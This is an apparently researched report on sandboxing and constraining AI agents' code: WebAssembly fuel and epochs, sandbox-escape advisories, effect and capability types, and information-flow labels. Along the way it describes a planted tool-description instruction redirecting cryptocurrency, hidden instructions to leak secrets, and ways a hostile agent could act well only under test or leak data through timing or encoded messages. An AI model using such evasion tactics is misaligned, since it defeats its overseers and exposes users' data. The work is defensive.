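Counting operations works as well for an agent's program as for a contract. The count doesn't depend on the machine, so a developer can reproduce a failure exactly. Fuel in WebAssembly runtimes relies on the same idea.

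A host that runs agents' code can deal with wrong gas values more easily than Ethereum can. It doesn't need thousands of machines to agree on the result, so it can combine the gas count with a timer, which would catch a program that runs for a long time but uses little gas. It can also change an operation's gas value without coordinating an upgrade across a network. Both measures matter because agents can search for such programs, as Perez and Livshits did, and a Python library contains far more operations to choose from than the roughly 100 instructions in Ethereum's bytecode.

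The host should avoid showing a program how much of its budget is left. Ethereum programs can read this number. EVM Threat Models points out that simulations often run with practically unlimited gas, so a contract that acts on the number may behave differently in a simulation than in a real transaction. A hostile agent could use this difference to write a program that behaves well only during tests.

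Gas fees are less useful against agents than they are on Ethereum. An Ethereum attacker pays for every attempt, but an agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions spends its user's money. The host therefore still needs to limit total spending across all runs.

Rollback makes it safe to run a contract to find out whether it fails. As the theorem on time budgets showed, a check that is always correct can take about as long as running the program, so a node may as well run the contract and discard the changes if it fails. This works because a contract can only change data inside the blockchain.

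An agent's program can change things outside the host. Suppose the customer-records program posts each duplicate to an outside service as soon as it finds one. If the host stops the program halfway, it can restore its own files, but the service keeps the posts. The host could hold back all messages until the program finishes. That would work for a program that only sends a summary at the end, but not for one that needs a reply before it can continue.

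Even inside the blockchain, rollback applies only to runs that fail. In 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract, and took more than 3.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The contract's rules permitted the transfers and the attacker paid for the gas, so the gas meter did not stop them. Ethereum's community had to agree to rewrite the shared record to reverse the theft.

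## What do WebAssembly runtimes limit?

WebAssembly runtimes can limit the instructions a program executes, the memory it uses and the requests it makes to the host system. They are much worse at limiting the work those requests cause. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from languages such as C and Rust. A runtime translates it into machine code and runs it. The Bytecode Alliance's *Introduction* describes Wasmtime, a widely used runtime that programmers can build into their own software.

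To run an agent's Python code, Willison compiled MicroPython, a small Python interpreter, to WebAssembly. Wasmtime runs the interpreter, which runs the agent's code.

### How WebAssembly confines a program

The runtime validates a program before running it. WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from a stack of values, and validation fixes the number and types of those values at every instruction, as *CHC-based Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs* (2026) explains. For example, an instruction that adds two whole numbers needs both on top of the stack, so the validator rejects any program that could reach that instruction with only one.

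Bytecode Alliance's *Security* lists further restrictions. Jumps and calls can go only to known destinations of the right type. The program also can't reach the memory that holds its return addresses, which many classic attacks overwrite. These restrictions don't stop a valid program from looping forever, and neither do ordinary types.

A program (the "guest") keeps its data in linear memory, a numbered row of bytes separate from the host's memory. This memory grows in pages of 64 KiB up to a maximum, typically 4 GiB. A guest with two pages can use addresses 0 to 131,071. If it tries to read four bytes starting at 131,070, two of them lie outside its memory, and the runtime stops it with an error called a trap. By default, Wasmtime leaves the address space around the guest's memory unusable, so the processor reports any access there and Wasmtime doesn't need to compare every address with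 the limit.

WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or sending a message, so a program can do these things only by calling functions that its host supplies. A standard set of these functions, called WASI, covers files, clocks, random numbers and networking, and a host can also define its own. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes ToolPro, which compiles Rust programs written by a language model and runs them in Wasmtime without access to files or a network. The programs get a single host function, which takes the name of a service, the data to send and a label marking the call as a read or a write. The host can log each call and check its label.

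### Counting instructions with fuel

Fuel is off by default in Wasmtime. When a host turns it on, it works as follows.

1. The host gives the guest a number of units.
2. While translating the guest into machine code, the compiler adds instructions that keep count of the units used.
3. At the start of every function and every round of a loop, the added code checks whether any fuel is left.
4. If none is left, Wasmtime either ends the program with a trap or pauses it and lets the host decide whether to continue.

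The checks can be this sparse because a program can't run for long without entering a function or starting another loop iteration. Between checks, it can overrun its budget only slightly.

Most instructions use one unit of fuel. Suppose a compiled version of the customer-records program executes 20 instructions for each comparison. A budget of 2 × 10¹⁰ units then covers 10⁹ comparisons, enough for 44,721 records. If the agent wrote the program in Python, the interpreter's own instructions also use fuel. At 500 instructions per comparison, the same budget covers 40 million comparisons, enough for 8,944 records.

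Fuel, like gas, is deterministic. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, the same program with the same fuel always stops at the same place, unless something else about the run varies.

The amount charged for each instruction matters as much for fuel as it does for gas. When Parsons (2022) asked how fuel worked in *Fuel and async execution*, a maintainer answered that roughly every instruction used one unit. Under that rule, an instruction that copies a gigabyte uses as much fuel as one that adds two numbers. Ethereum had the same problem with operations that used too little gas for the work they did. alexcrichton's *Test/adjust fuel consumption in bulk* (2026), a change to Wasmtime's code, finished the move to charging such instructions by size. Hosts can now set the rates, and Bytecode Alliance's *VariableOperatorCost* lists separate ones for each byte copied,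 each page of memory added and each table element filled.

The reviewer of that change said the project has never guaranteed what one unit of fuel means. A budget that suits a program today may therefore be too small or too large after an upgrade, so a host should measure its usual programs again after each one.

### Watching the clock with epochs

Epoch interruption is a lower-overhead way to stop a guest. The host keeps a counter, called the epoch, and increments it at regular intervals. Each guest has a deadline, and its compiled code checks the epoch against that deadline at the start of each function and loop iteration. If the host increments the epoch every 10 milliseconds and sets the deadline 100 increments ahead, the guest stops after about a second.

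The epoch counter follows the clock, so the same program may stop early in one run, stop later in another and finish in a third. However, epochs slow programs less than fuel does. The project puts the slowdown from epochs at around 10%, and its Bytecode Alliance reference pages report that in some measurements programs ran up to two to three times as fast with epochs as with fuel.

The 10% slowdown varies by program. In spring 2026 the Wasmtime contributor erikrose reported a 14.4% slowdown for SpiderMonkey, a JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly. A proposed replacement reduced this to 2.8%. With the new method, the guest reads from a particular page of memory instead of comparing two numbers, and the host makes that page unreadable when time is up. The reference pages still mark the new method as unfinished.

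A guest can't avoid the epoch checks, but one long instruction can delay them. Wasmtime checks the epoch only once, before copying a block of memory. A guest with 128 GiB of memory could copy all of it in one instruction, which would take about 14 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second. With a memory cap of 256 MiB, the longest copy would take less than 0.03 seconds.

In a Bytecode Alliance discussion in May 2026, a maintainer advised setting the limit in clock time and using fuel or epochs only to return control to the host at regular intervals. The host then checks the clock and decides whether to resume the guest. This suits a server that must share its processors fairly, but it loses the repeatable stopping point that helps an agent find its mistake.

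### Caps on memory

A host can cap linear memory below the 4 GiB maximum, for example at 256 MiB, which is 4,096 pages. If the customer-records program tries to hold a million records of a kilobyte each, it needs about 15,000 pages, so its requests for more memory fail long before it has read the whole file. Tables, which hold references to functions and other objects, are outside linear memory and need a separate cap.

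Wasmtime also limits the stack space for a guest's calls to 512 KiB by default. This limit can't stop a host function from using too much stack. If the host's thread runs out of stack, the operating system usually ends the whole process, along with any other guests in it.

All these caps apply to each guest separately. Four guests that each use 4 GiB would fill a machine with 16 GiB, so the host also has to limit how many run at once.

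### Work that fuel misses

A host call uses one unit of fuel, however much work it causes, unless the host function's code deducts more. Suppose a guest runs a loop that makes one file request per iteration. Each iteration uses 10 units of fuel, and each request keeps the disk busy for 5 milliseconds. A budget of 10⁹ units allows 100 million requests, enough to keep the disk busy for almost six days.

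Waiting uses no fuel either. In Willison's sandbox, the interpreter keeps an agent's variables between runs by calling a host function that returns only when new code arrives. The interpreter could wait indefinitely. According to the reference pages, neither fuel nor epochs can interrupt a guest that is waiting inside a host call. The pages suggest asynchronous host functions, which pause the guest and let the host cancel the wait after a timeout.

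A runtime starts counting fuel only after it has compiled the program. The design notes for Crabbox, a project that budgets its automated tests in fuel, say that the budget excludes both compilation and ordinary time spent in host functions. An agent could therefore submit a program that uses little fuel but takes a long time to compile. Bytecode Alliance's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* classifies an endless loop that fuel fails to stop as a vulnerability, but an endless loop in the compiler as an ordinary bug. Bytecode Alliance's *Lucet security overview*, which covers an older runtime, advised administrators to limit the size of the input or put the compiler under operating-system limits. The same precautions make sense for a host that compiles agents' code.

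Host functions can also use memory that the guest's cap doesn't cover. *CVE-2026-27204 Detail*, a February 2026 entry in NIST's vulnerability database, reports that guests could exhaust the host's resources through WASI because Wasmtime didn't properly limit what the host allocated on their behalf. The fix added quotas, including one on the data passed through host calls. In updates to older versions, alexcrichton set the quotas very high, at 2 GiB for example, so that existing programs would keep working. Wasmtime 42 and later have stricter defaults.

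### A guest that took over the disk

Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*, measured how much harm a guest can do through host calls it is allowed to make. They traced which operating-system functions a guest could reach through Wasmtime and another runtime, Wasmer. They then wrote hostile guests and ran them in Wasmtime 24.0.0 and Wasmer 4.3.2 on one desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a 1 TB hard disk. They measured how fast another program could use the disk or the network while each guest ran.

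With no guest running, the other program could read 456 MB and write 237.5 MB a second. One guest in Wasmtime used about 10% of the processor and cut these rates to 28 MB and 0.1 MB a second. Another used only 0.09% and cut them to 0.04 MB and 0.02 MB. Wasmer's file functions gave similar results. Wasmer also let guests open network connections, and a guest using less than 3% of the processor reduced the network speed available to others from 875 to 62 megabits a second.

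A guest's own processor use is a poor measure of how much it slows down other programs. Programs share the disk, and when one sends it many slow requests, the others have to wait. The operating system also does much of the work for a guest. When a guest asks it to save data, the system's background threads may organise the writing, update the disk's records and respond when the disk has finished, but the system doesn't add that processor time to the guest's total.

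During the first attack, the guest accounted for 10% of processor use, but the processor was busy about 25% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute the other 15% to work that the guest pushed onto the operating system. That figure may be too high because it may include time spent waiting for the disk. They calculated it from the processor's idle time, and their monitoring tool, dstat, doesn't count such waiting as idle. The measured loss of disk speed doesn't depend on that calculation, but it might be smaller on a solid-state drive, because hard disks are particularly slow at handling many small requests.

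### How much can a host prevent?

The simplest protection against the file attacks is to give the guest no directories. The attacks need access to at least one, and WASI lets a guest open only files in directories it has received. The customer-records program doesn't need any, because the host could read the file itself and supply a function that returns the next record. This approach is harder to use with a coding agent that has to edit and test a whole project.

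If a guest needs files, the host can limit how many requests the guest makes. With a limit of 100 requests per run, the guest in the earlier example could keep the disk busy for only half a second. Wasmtime's new quota instead limits the amount of data. A request to finish saving a file involves almost no data, so the quota may do little against the slowdowns that Yu and colleagues measured. The official advisory, in the copy on GitLab, describes the quota as a "relatively coarse fix" and recommends that hosts check their own functions for similar problems.

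The operating system can add limits too. Yu and colleagues recommend the XFS file system, which can cap the disk space and number of files a guest uses, and cgroups, a Linux feature that limits a process's processor time, disk traffic and network traffic. The host has to set up both, because neither runtime did so.

Yu and colleagues expect these limits to stop a guest from simply using up a resource, but not to stop every attack. A guest can slow the disk without using much processor time or moving much data, and some of the work happens outside the process that the cgroup controls. They suggest also limiting how often a program may make particular system requests. An expert would have to set those limits for each kind of program, since many ordinary programs need the same requests. Charging all the work to the right guest might require extensive changes to the kernel. They didn't report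 measurements with any of these defences in place, so it's unclear how much of the slowdown would remain.

They also reject fuel as unsuitable for long-running servers, because it could interrupt a service that is working normally. That objection hardly applies to an agent's script, which should finish in seconds. Combining fuel with a timeout of, say, 30 seconds would also limit how long the guest could slow the disk, provided the agent couldn't immediately restart the program.

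### Flaws in the sandbox itself

Every limit described so far depends on the trusted base. *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022) says that WebAssembly's security properties hold only if the runtime implements them correctly. If a compiler bug lets a guest write outside its linear memory, the guest may be able to change the host's data, including the record of its remaining fuel.

Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced fixes for 12 security problems on one day, three times as many as in all of 2025. Two were critical flaws that could let a guest program escape its sandbox, and they doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. Others could crash the host or reveal another guest's data. Neither critical flaw affected the most common setup, in which Wasmtime's main compiler, Cranelift, produces code for Intel and AMD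 processors.

Another 2026 advisory, RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes*, rates the severity of a file-access flaw at 8.8 out of 10. In October, The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported two more escapes through Cranelift, one of them only on ARM processors. On December 4, OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) listed another critical compiler flaw, rated 9.8, that version 51.0.1 fixes.

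People are now searching harder for flaws in Wasmtime, so these numbers don't show that it is getting worse. In a three-week search, the team used language models to find 11 of the 12 April flaws, some of which had been in the code for a long time. The search found nothing new in its last week, but it probably missed at least one of the flaws fixed in October. *Wasmtime Patches Two Critical Sandbox Escapes* (Delgado, 2026) reports that the October fixes included one for version 36, which was already in use in April.

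The project can now find and fix flaws faster, but a hostile agent or its operator can search the same public code with similar models. Hosts that run agents' code therefore need to install updates quickly.

Limits can introduce new flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* lists a flaw from 2022 that let certain guests make Wasmtime use memory it had already released, but only on hosts that had turned on epoch interruption.

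### What verification has achieved

Researchers have formally verified the "lowering rules", an important part of the Cranelift compiler. *CLIR* (2026) explains that each rule matches a pattern in the compiler's internal version of a program and replaces it with machine instructions. The proofs are meant to show that these instructions do the same thing as the pattern.

Even so, one of April's critical flaws was in a lowering rule. It entered the code in Wasmtime version 32, after the earlier proof, and nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes. When the team updated the model, verification found the flaw. The team now plans to run the verification automatically on every change to the rules.

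Even an up-to-date proof of Cranelift's rules would have covered only part of the problem, because nine of the 11 flaws that the team found using language models were outside Cranelift. Four of the nine were in Winch, a newer compiler that Wasmtime also offers, and three were in code that passes text between guest programs.

Software built around the runtime can add flaws of its own. Pyodide is a version of Python for WebAssembly, designed for web browsers. Underhill (2026, *DEF CON 34*) reports that flaws in sandboxes built on Pyodide affected seven products and could have exposed sensitive resources on the host.

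### The processor and the layers below

Even a correct runtime can leak data through the processor. Modern processors predict which instructions come next and start running them early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Spectre attacks measure those traces to infer data that the program isn't allowed to read. A guest can do this without completing a forbidden memory access, so the ordinary bounds check doesn't stop it.

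Wasmtime only partly protects against a processor's wrong guesses. It covers guesses made when a program looks up a function in a table or chooses between several jump targets. It protects ordinary memory accesses only in a slower mode that checks every address explicitly. The project expects to add more protections as research continues.

Many hosts instead run agents' code in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. Virtual machines have a trusted base too. Vercel, a cloud company, uses them to run code from customers and AI agents, and offered rewards for ways to break out. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive confirmed in October that a researcher had found a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The researcher described going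 from inside a virtual machine to full control of the host.

A host can run Wasmtime inside a virtual machine. A guest that escapes from Wasmtime would still need a flaw in KVM to reach the host. A Spectre attack might get around both layers, because they share a processor. Especially sensitive data is safer on a different machine from the agent's code.

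## Can types limit side effects?

Types can limit which side effects a program has, what those effects act on and how often they happen. A step budget doesn't limit these, because posting raw customer records takes no more steps than posting a summary of them. A program that passes the type check can still take a permitted action that is a bad idea.

### Effects in a function's type

An ordinary function type gives the type of the input and the type of the output. In an effect system, it also lists what the function may do along the way. The customer-records program might have three parts:

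read : FileName →{file} List(Record)

summarise : List(Record) → Text

post : Address × Text →{network} Unit

The braces list the effects, and Unit is the type of a result that carries no information. A function with no effects, like summarise, is "pure". A function that calls others has all their effects too, so an agent can't hide a post inside a nested call. If the host requires summarise to be pure, the checker rejects any version that contains a post, even on a branch that never runs.

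Haskell has a coarser version of this, which marks the type of any code that does input or output with IO. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses it to control agents. In the paper's system, ELBA, a developer calls a function named "agent" with a prompt, a list of functions the agent's code may use, and the type the result must have. A language model writes a Haskell program, and ELBA runs the program only if it has that type. Otherwise the model gets the error message and tries again.

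One of the paper's examples is a calculator whose result must be a whole number. If a user asks it to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial, the model may write a program that does both. That program has an IO type, so ELBA never runs it.

Most agents need some effects. For an agent that compiles bibliographies, Zhou and colleagues define a new effect type with only three operations: search a database of computer science papers, fetch an entry, and add an entry to a file. The add operation accepts only values of a type that the agent's code can't construct, so every entry must come from the database. In a test of 100 tasks, the ELBA agent got no details wrong in 925 citations, while an agent with an ordinary search tool got details wrong in 19 of 1,002.

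An ELBA program can call further agents, and the type checker limits them to the same effects or fewer. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer and runs it. The theorem adds no new guarantees, so agents can write endless loops if the language allows them.

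### Permissions that code must hold

The effect "file" covers every file on the machine, but capabilities are more specific. A capability is an unforgeable value that a program must hold to perform a given effect. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the idea in 1966. WebAssembly's file functions work this way, since a guest program can open files only in directories it has been given.

In ELBA, the function that reads a file takes a value of type Path instead of a string. A program that passes the string "/etc/passwd" fails the type check. A program that has a Path for one directory can derive Paths for the files inside it. ELBA follows any links when the program runs and refuses a Path that leads outside the original directory, so this protection is partly a run-time check.

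A function can hold an ordinary capability without its type showing it. For example, a function from text to text might hold a file handle and secretly save everything it receives. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an experimental Scala feature that records such capabilities in types. If a function holds the file handle f, its type is Text →{f} Text, and the compiler rejects it wherever the program needs a pure function.

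Their system, TACIT, compiles an agent's code with this check before running it. It can also grant a capability for only part of a program, such as access to the files in one directory inside a marked block. If an agent tries to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects the code because the function's type would have to refer to a capability that doesn't exist outside the block.

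Models lost little performance by writing in this style. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models completed between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks by writing typed Scala than by making ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the structured data and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software repairs, they tested one model, and its success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, or five fewer repairs. These results reflect the effect of the language more than the effect of a strict policy.

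### One post, to one address

A program can use an ordinary capability any number of times, but if the capability has an affine type, the program can use it at most once. Hofmann's LFPL applies the same rule to memory cells.

For the customer-records program, let Post[a] be the affine type of a permission to send one message to address *a*. The host supplies

send : Post[a] × Text →{network} Unit

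and requires the agent's program to have the type

main : List(Record) × Post[a] →{network} Unit,

where *a* is the address of the reporting service. This program passes:

main(records, p) = send(p, summarise(records)).

The type rules out several other programs.

- A program that sends two messages uses p twice, so the checker rejects it.
- A program that sends to address *b* needs a value of type Post[b]. It has none and can't create one.
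- A program might put p inside a function and call the function twice. The checker prevents this by making any function that holds p affine too.

A program may mention p on both branches of a test, because only one branch runs. It may also post nothing, for example if the file is damaged. A linear type, which requires exactly one use, would force the program to post something even then.

This rule makes failures hard to handle. If the connection drops during the post, the program has already used its permission and can't try again. The host could issue another permission, but after a timeout it may not know whether the message arrived.

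The type also covers only one run, so the host must keep its own records to enforce a limit across runs. *Agenra* (2026) describes a run-time system of this kind, in which a reviewer approves one exact message to one recipient. The attempt uses up the approval even if the sending tool fails. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) adds that a single transaction must use up the permit and perform the effect, unless the recipient redeems the permit itself. Without one of these safeguards, two copies of a program could both pass the check before either had used up the permit.

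ELBA doesn't have one-use permissions yet. Zhou and colleagues suggest linear types as a way to add them.

### Permissions that end with the subtask

An agent may need a permission many times during one part of a task and not at all afterwards. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. It checks each tool call as the agent makes it and doesn't analyse programs in advance.

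In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. A written contract gives it access to the first file from the start and lets it request access to the second. PORTICO grants that request with a temporary permission, withdraws the permission once the tests pass, and refuses later attempts to use it. The agent can't extend its access by saying it hasn't finished, because PORTICO responds only to trusted events such as a test result.

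Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that never withdrew permissions. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused all ten times, while the other version allowed it every time.

The agent finished fewer tasks under PORTICO than under a fixed list of allowed tools, completing 161 rather than 180 in a set of 185 coding runs with Qwen3-Coder 30B. It completed about a fifth when it couldn't request more than its initial permissions. In a separate set of tests with tempting but forbidden resources, the agent broke the contract in 82% of runs under the fixed list and in none of 85 under PORTICO. The monitor and the scorer both relied on that contract to define violations, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. In six further cases, Santos-Grueiro scored the runs against a separate file that the monitor never read. PORTICO stopped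 all six forbidden writes, and the version without withdrawal allowed all six.

The blocks in TACIT also end access, but at a fixed place in the program. A compiler can't determine when the tests will pass, so a permission that depends on such an event needs a run-time monitor.

### Permissions for other people's tools

Agents also rely on tool servers, which are programs by other developers that connect an agent to maps, databases or files. These servers often run with all the permissions of the user's account. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives each server a manifest, modelled on the permission lists of Android apps, that declares the permissions it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves particular directories and addresses, and a container blocks everything else while the server runs.

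A language model can draft the manifest from the server's code. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, and 17 of the 21 who gave a verdict accepted the draft. The researchers also wrote 48 manifests by hand, and the model's version was identical for 28 of them. Most of the differences were permissions that the model had left out, which would make a server fail rather than give it too much access.

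The container stopped nine attacks, including one in which a maps server secretly sent its requests to a different address. It delayed a server's start by up to about 0.4 seconds and each operation by less than a millisecond. The researchers measured these delays but not how many tasks agents completed.

Other attacks got through because they used only permitted actions. In one, the description of a clock tool contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another account. The transfer tool still contacted its usual service, so it stayed within its permissions. A type such as Post[a] would also allow this attack if it fixed the service's address but not the account that received the money.

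### Where the data goes

The customer-records program could satisfy its type and still put every raw record into its one message. Sandboxes have this problem too. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent may have permission to read a private file and permission to contact its cloud-hosted model, and can leak the file by combining the two.

Information-flow control tracks data after a program has read it. In the simplest version, every value is labeled "secret" or "public". Anything the program computes from a secret value is secret, and secret values may not reach public outputs. The checker also has to check branches. Suppose a program posts "A" if a customer owes money and "B" otherwise. Neither message contains the customer's record, but anyone who sees the message learns whether the customer owes money. The checker therefore rejects any public output inside a branch that depends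 on a secret.

The aim is "noninterference", which means that public outputs don't depend on secrets. Pérez-Acle proved this confidentiality rule undecidable, so the checker has to reject some programs that leak nothing.

TACIT puts the contents of protected files in a wrapper type called Classified. A program can apply only pure functions to a wrapped value, and the result stays wrapped. If the program prints the value, the user sees the text but the agent's cloud model receives only a row of asterisks. To summarise a document, the program can pass it to a separate, trusted model, whose answer is also wrapped.

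Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials for each of two models, with and without the wrapper. In 120 trials, a file or tool output contained hidden instructions to reveal secrets. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets.

| Model | No leak, with wrapper | No leak, without | Tasks completed, with wrapper | Tasks completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
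| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The completion rates cover only the 120 trials with a legitimate task. Without the wrapper, the models still resisted nearly all the hidden instructions, but MiniMax revealed secrets in response to 8 of the 11 direct requests. Claude completed fewer tasks without the wrapper partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on agents, TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 attempts. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another one, which the benchmark counted as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion rates as comparable to those of CaMeL, a system that tracks data while a program runs, but the averages obscure large differences for particular models and types of task. With o4-mini-high, agents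 completed 53% of the office tasks under TACIT and 81% under CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they completed 64% of the travel tasks under TACIT and 1% under CaMeL.

ELBA checks information flow at run time using LIO, an existing Haskell library. The library keeps a label for everything a computation has read. Once the computation has read an untrusted web page, LIO stops it from writing to places that require trusted data.

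Zhou and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack. All four models resisted every attack even without labels, so the researchers strengthened the attacks. Whenever an agent inside the program read the attacker's text, ELBA replaced that agent's instructions with that text. Each model faced 735 such trials.

| Model | Attacks resisted, with labels | Attacks resisted, without | Tasks completed, with labels | Tasks completed, without |
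|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The labels stopped every attack but cut the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%. Even when nobody attacked, agents completed 8 to 10 of 21 tasks with the labels, compared with 14 to 18 without them. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the labels as a first filter, so that people need to approve only the actions that the labels block.

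Strict labels would also block the customer-records program, because a summary of secret records is itself secret. Somebody has to authorise its release, which researchers call declassification. If the program may post any text, a hostile agent can encode the records in it. Restricting each post to a whole number below one million, such as the number of duplicates, means its content can reveal at most 20 bits. A single-use permission to post then limits the whole run to 20 bits, provided the program has no other way to send a signal.

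### Secrets in the running time

A program can also reveal information through its running time. For example, a login check might compare a guess with the password one byte at a time and stop at the first difference. The longer it runs, the more leading bytes are correct. An attacker who can measure this precisely needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or 2,048 for an eight-byte password, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible passwords.

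*Verifying and Synthesizing Constant-Resource Implementations with Types* (Ngo, Dehesa-Azuara and colleagues, 2017) adapts AARA to find such leaks. Ordinary AARA gives an upper bound on resource use because it lets a program discard units it doesn't need. If the rules forbid discarding units, every path through a well-typed program must use exactly the same number for inputs of a given size.

In their version of the login check, each comparison uses 5 units and reaching the end uses 1. An eight-byte password needs 5 × 8 + 1 = 41 units if every byte matches. If the first byte is wrong, the original program stops after 5 units, so an observer can tell the two cases apart. The repaired program uses another 36 units before it answers. The programmer marks places where padding could go, and the analysis calculates how much each one needs. The padding makes the fast paths use as many units as the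 slowest, so the worst case stays the same.

Ngo and colleagues let the checker balance resource use over any larger part of a program that contains a branch, because requiring every branch to have constant resource use would be too strict. For example, a program might use a secret to choose between two lists, reverse the one it didn't choose, and later reverse the one it did. The two branches use different amounts of resources if the lists have different lengths, but the whole program always reverses both lists. The checker also uses secrecy labels, so that only the parts that depend on secrets need constant resource use. The guarantee protects the contents of a secret but not its size.

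When a program's resource use varies, upper and lower bounds on that use limit how much information it can leak. If the use is a whole number between ℓ and *u*, an observer can see at most *u* − ℓ + 1 different values, so each run reveals at most log₂(*u* − ℓ + 1) bits. For an unpadded comparison, the tool found bounds of 7 and 16*n* + 7 steps. With *n* = 10, that allows 161 values, or about 7.3 bits. The tool also proved, in 14 seconds, that a 306-line encryption program had constant resource use.

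These proofs cover only the resource use included in the cost model. Caches, compiler optimisations and instructions whose speed depends on their inputs can make a "constant" program's actual running time vary. Ngo and colleagues also assume the attacker sees only the total resource use, after the program has finished.

An agent could deliberately leak a secret through timing. Odersky and colleagues exclude such leaks from TACIT's guarantee, because a pure function's running time can still depend on the secret it processes. An agent's code could loop for a second if a chosen binary digit of a wrapped number is 1 and finish at once if it is 0. The call's duration would reveal one bit to the cloud model, and 34 calls would reveal a ten-digit phone number.

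A meter can make timing leaks worse. If the host reports how much fuel a program used, the agent can measure the program's work more exactly than it could with a clock. Even a message that the budget has run out can reveal one bit of information. The host can hide the fuel count and return every result that involves secrets after the same fixed delay, but then each of those jobs takes as long as the longest one allowed.

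### Who writes the permissions?

Every method in this section enforces a policy that someone else has to write correctly. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against written rules, and reports a contest in which people tried to trick an agent into forbidden actions. They succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under permissive rules, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under restrictive rules. Rules that refused everything would also have stopped every attempt, so the result means little without a count of the legitimate work that still got done.

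PORTICO grants access to the wrong file if the contract lists it. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each of the two customer service domains needed a few hundred more. An agent can draft such definitions, but a person has to review them before the agent starts, or the agent would be choosing its own permissions.

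Reviewing a type should be easier than reviewing a program. The type of main in the running example fits on one line and covers every program the agent might write for the task. A user who reads that line once may pay more attention than one who has to approve 50 commands.

Even a careful policy leaves some judgment to the agent. If the agent is allowed to refund one customer, it can pick the wrong one. The host could specify the customer and the amount in the type, but then the host would be making the decision instead of the agent.

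### Code that the checker never sees

Haskell, like most typed languages, has features that turn off its checks, such as unsafePerformIO, a function that makes code with side effects look pure. The ELBA paper points to Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language that excludes such features. TACIT similarly bans unchecked type conversions and other loopholes in the agent's code. Library authors can still mark a module as safe without a proof, and a mistake in that module would undermine the guarantee for every program that uses it.

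The types also don't constrain code outside the language. When a TACIT program runs an outside command, the only limit is the list of allowed commands, and including an interpreter on the list would defeat that limit. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and running the whole system inside a sandbox.

Python and shell commands have no such types, but a host can still enforce part of main's type on them at run time. It could run the Python program in WebAssembly and give it a single host function, which posts to one fixed address and fails on the second call. The program then couldn't reach another address or post twice. But the host would catch a second post only when the program attempted it, after the first had gone out, and would have no guarantee about what the first contained.

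## What has happened when agents' code ran under limits?

When researchers have run agents' code under limits, most of the limits have held. Some have also stopped useful work, and limits on single runs have often left total resource use across runs unlimited. Nearly all of this evidence concerns mistakes or hostile users, not agents that tried to defeat a limit.

### Correct code that uses more than it needs

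AI-written code often works but uses more time and memory than code written by people. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, followed 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's editing tools recorded which parts came from AI as people and agents wrote them. AI's share of the code with a known origin rose from 29% to 69% over the year.

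The researchers looked most closely at C++, a language programmers choose when speed matters. Teams withdrew AI-written changes about 10% less often than human-written ones. But the AI-written code had about twice as many loops, made fewer calls to standard library functions, and drew 39% more warnings about needless copying. Over the year, the compute used by mostly AI-written functions grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written ones, a gap of about 5%. The gap for memory was about 8%.

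Programmers may have given AI different tasks from the ones they did themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference. The "AI" group also mixes simple autocomplete with agents, and models changed during the year. On the other hand, all this code had passed review before it ran. An agent's script usually runs without review, so it may waste more.

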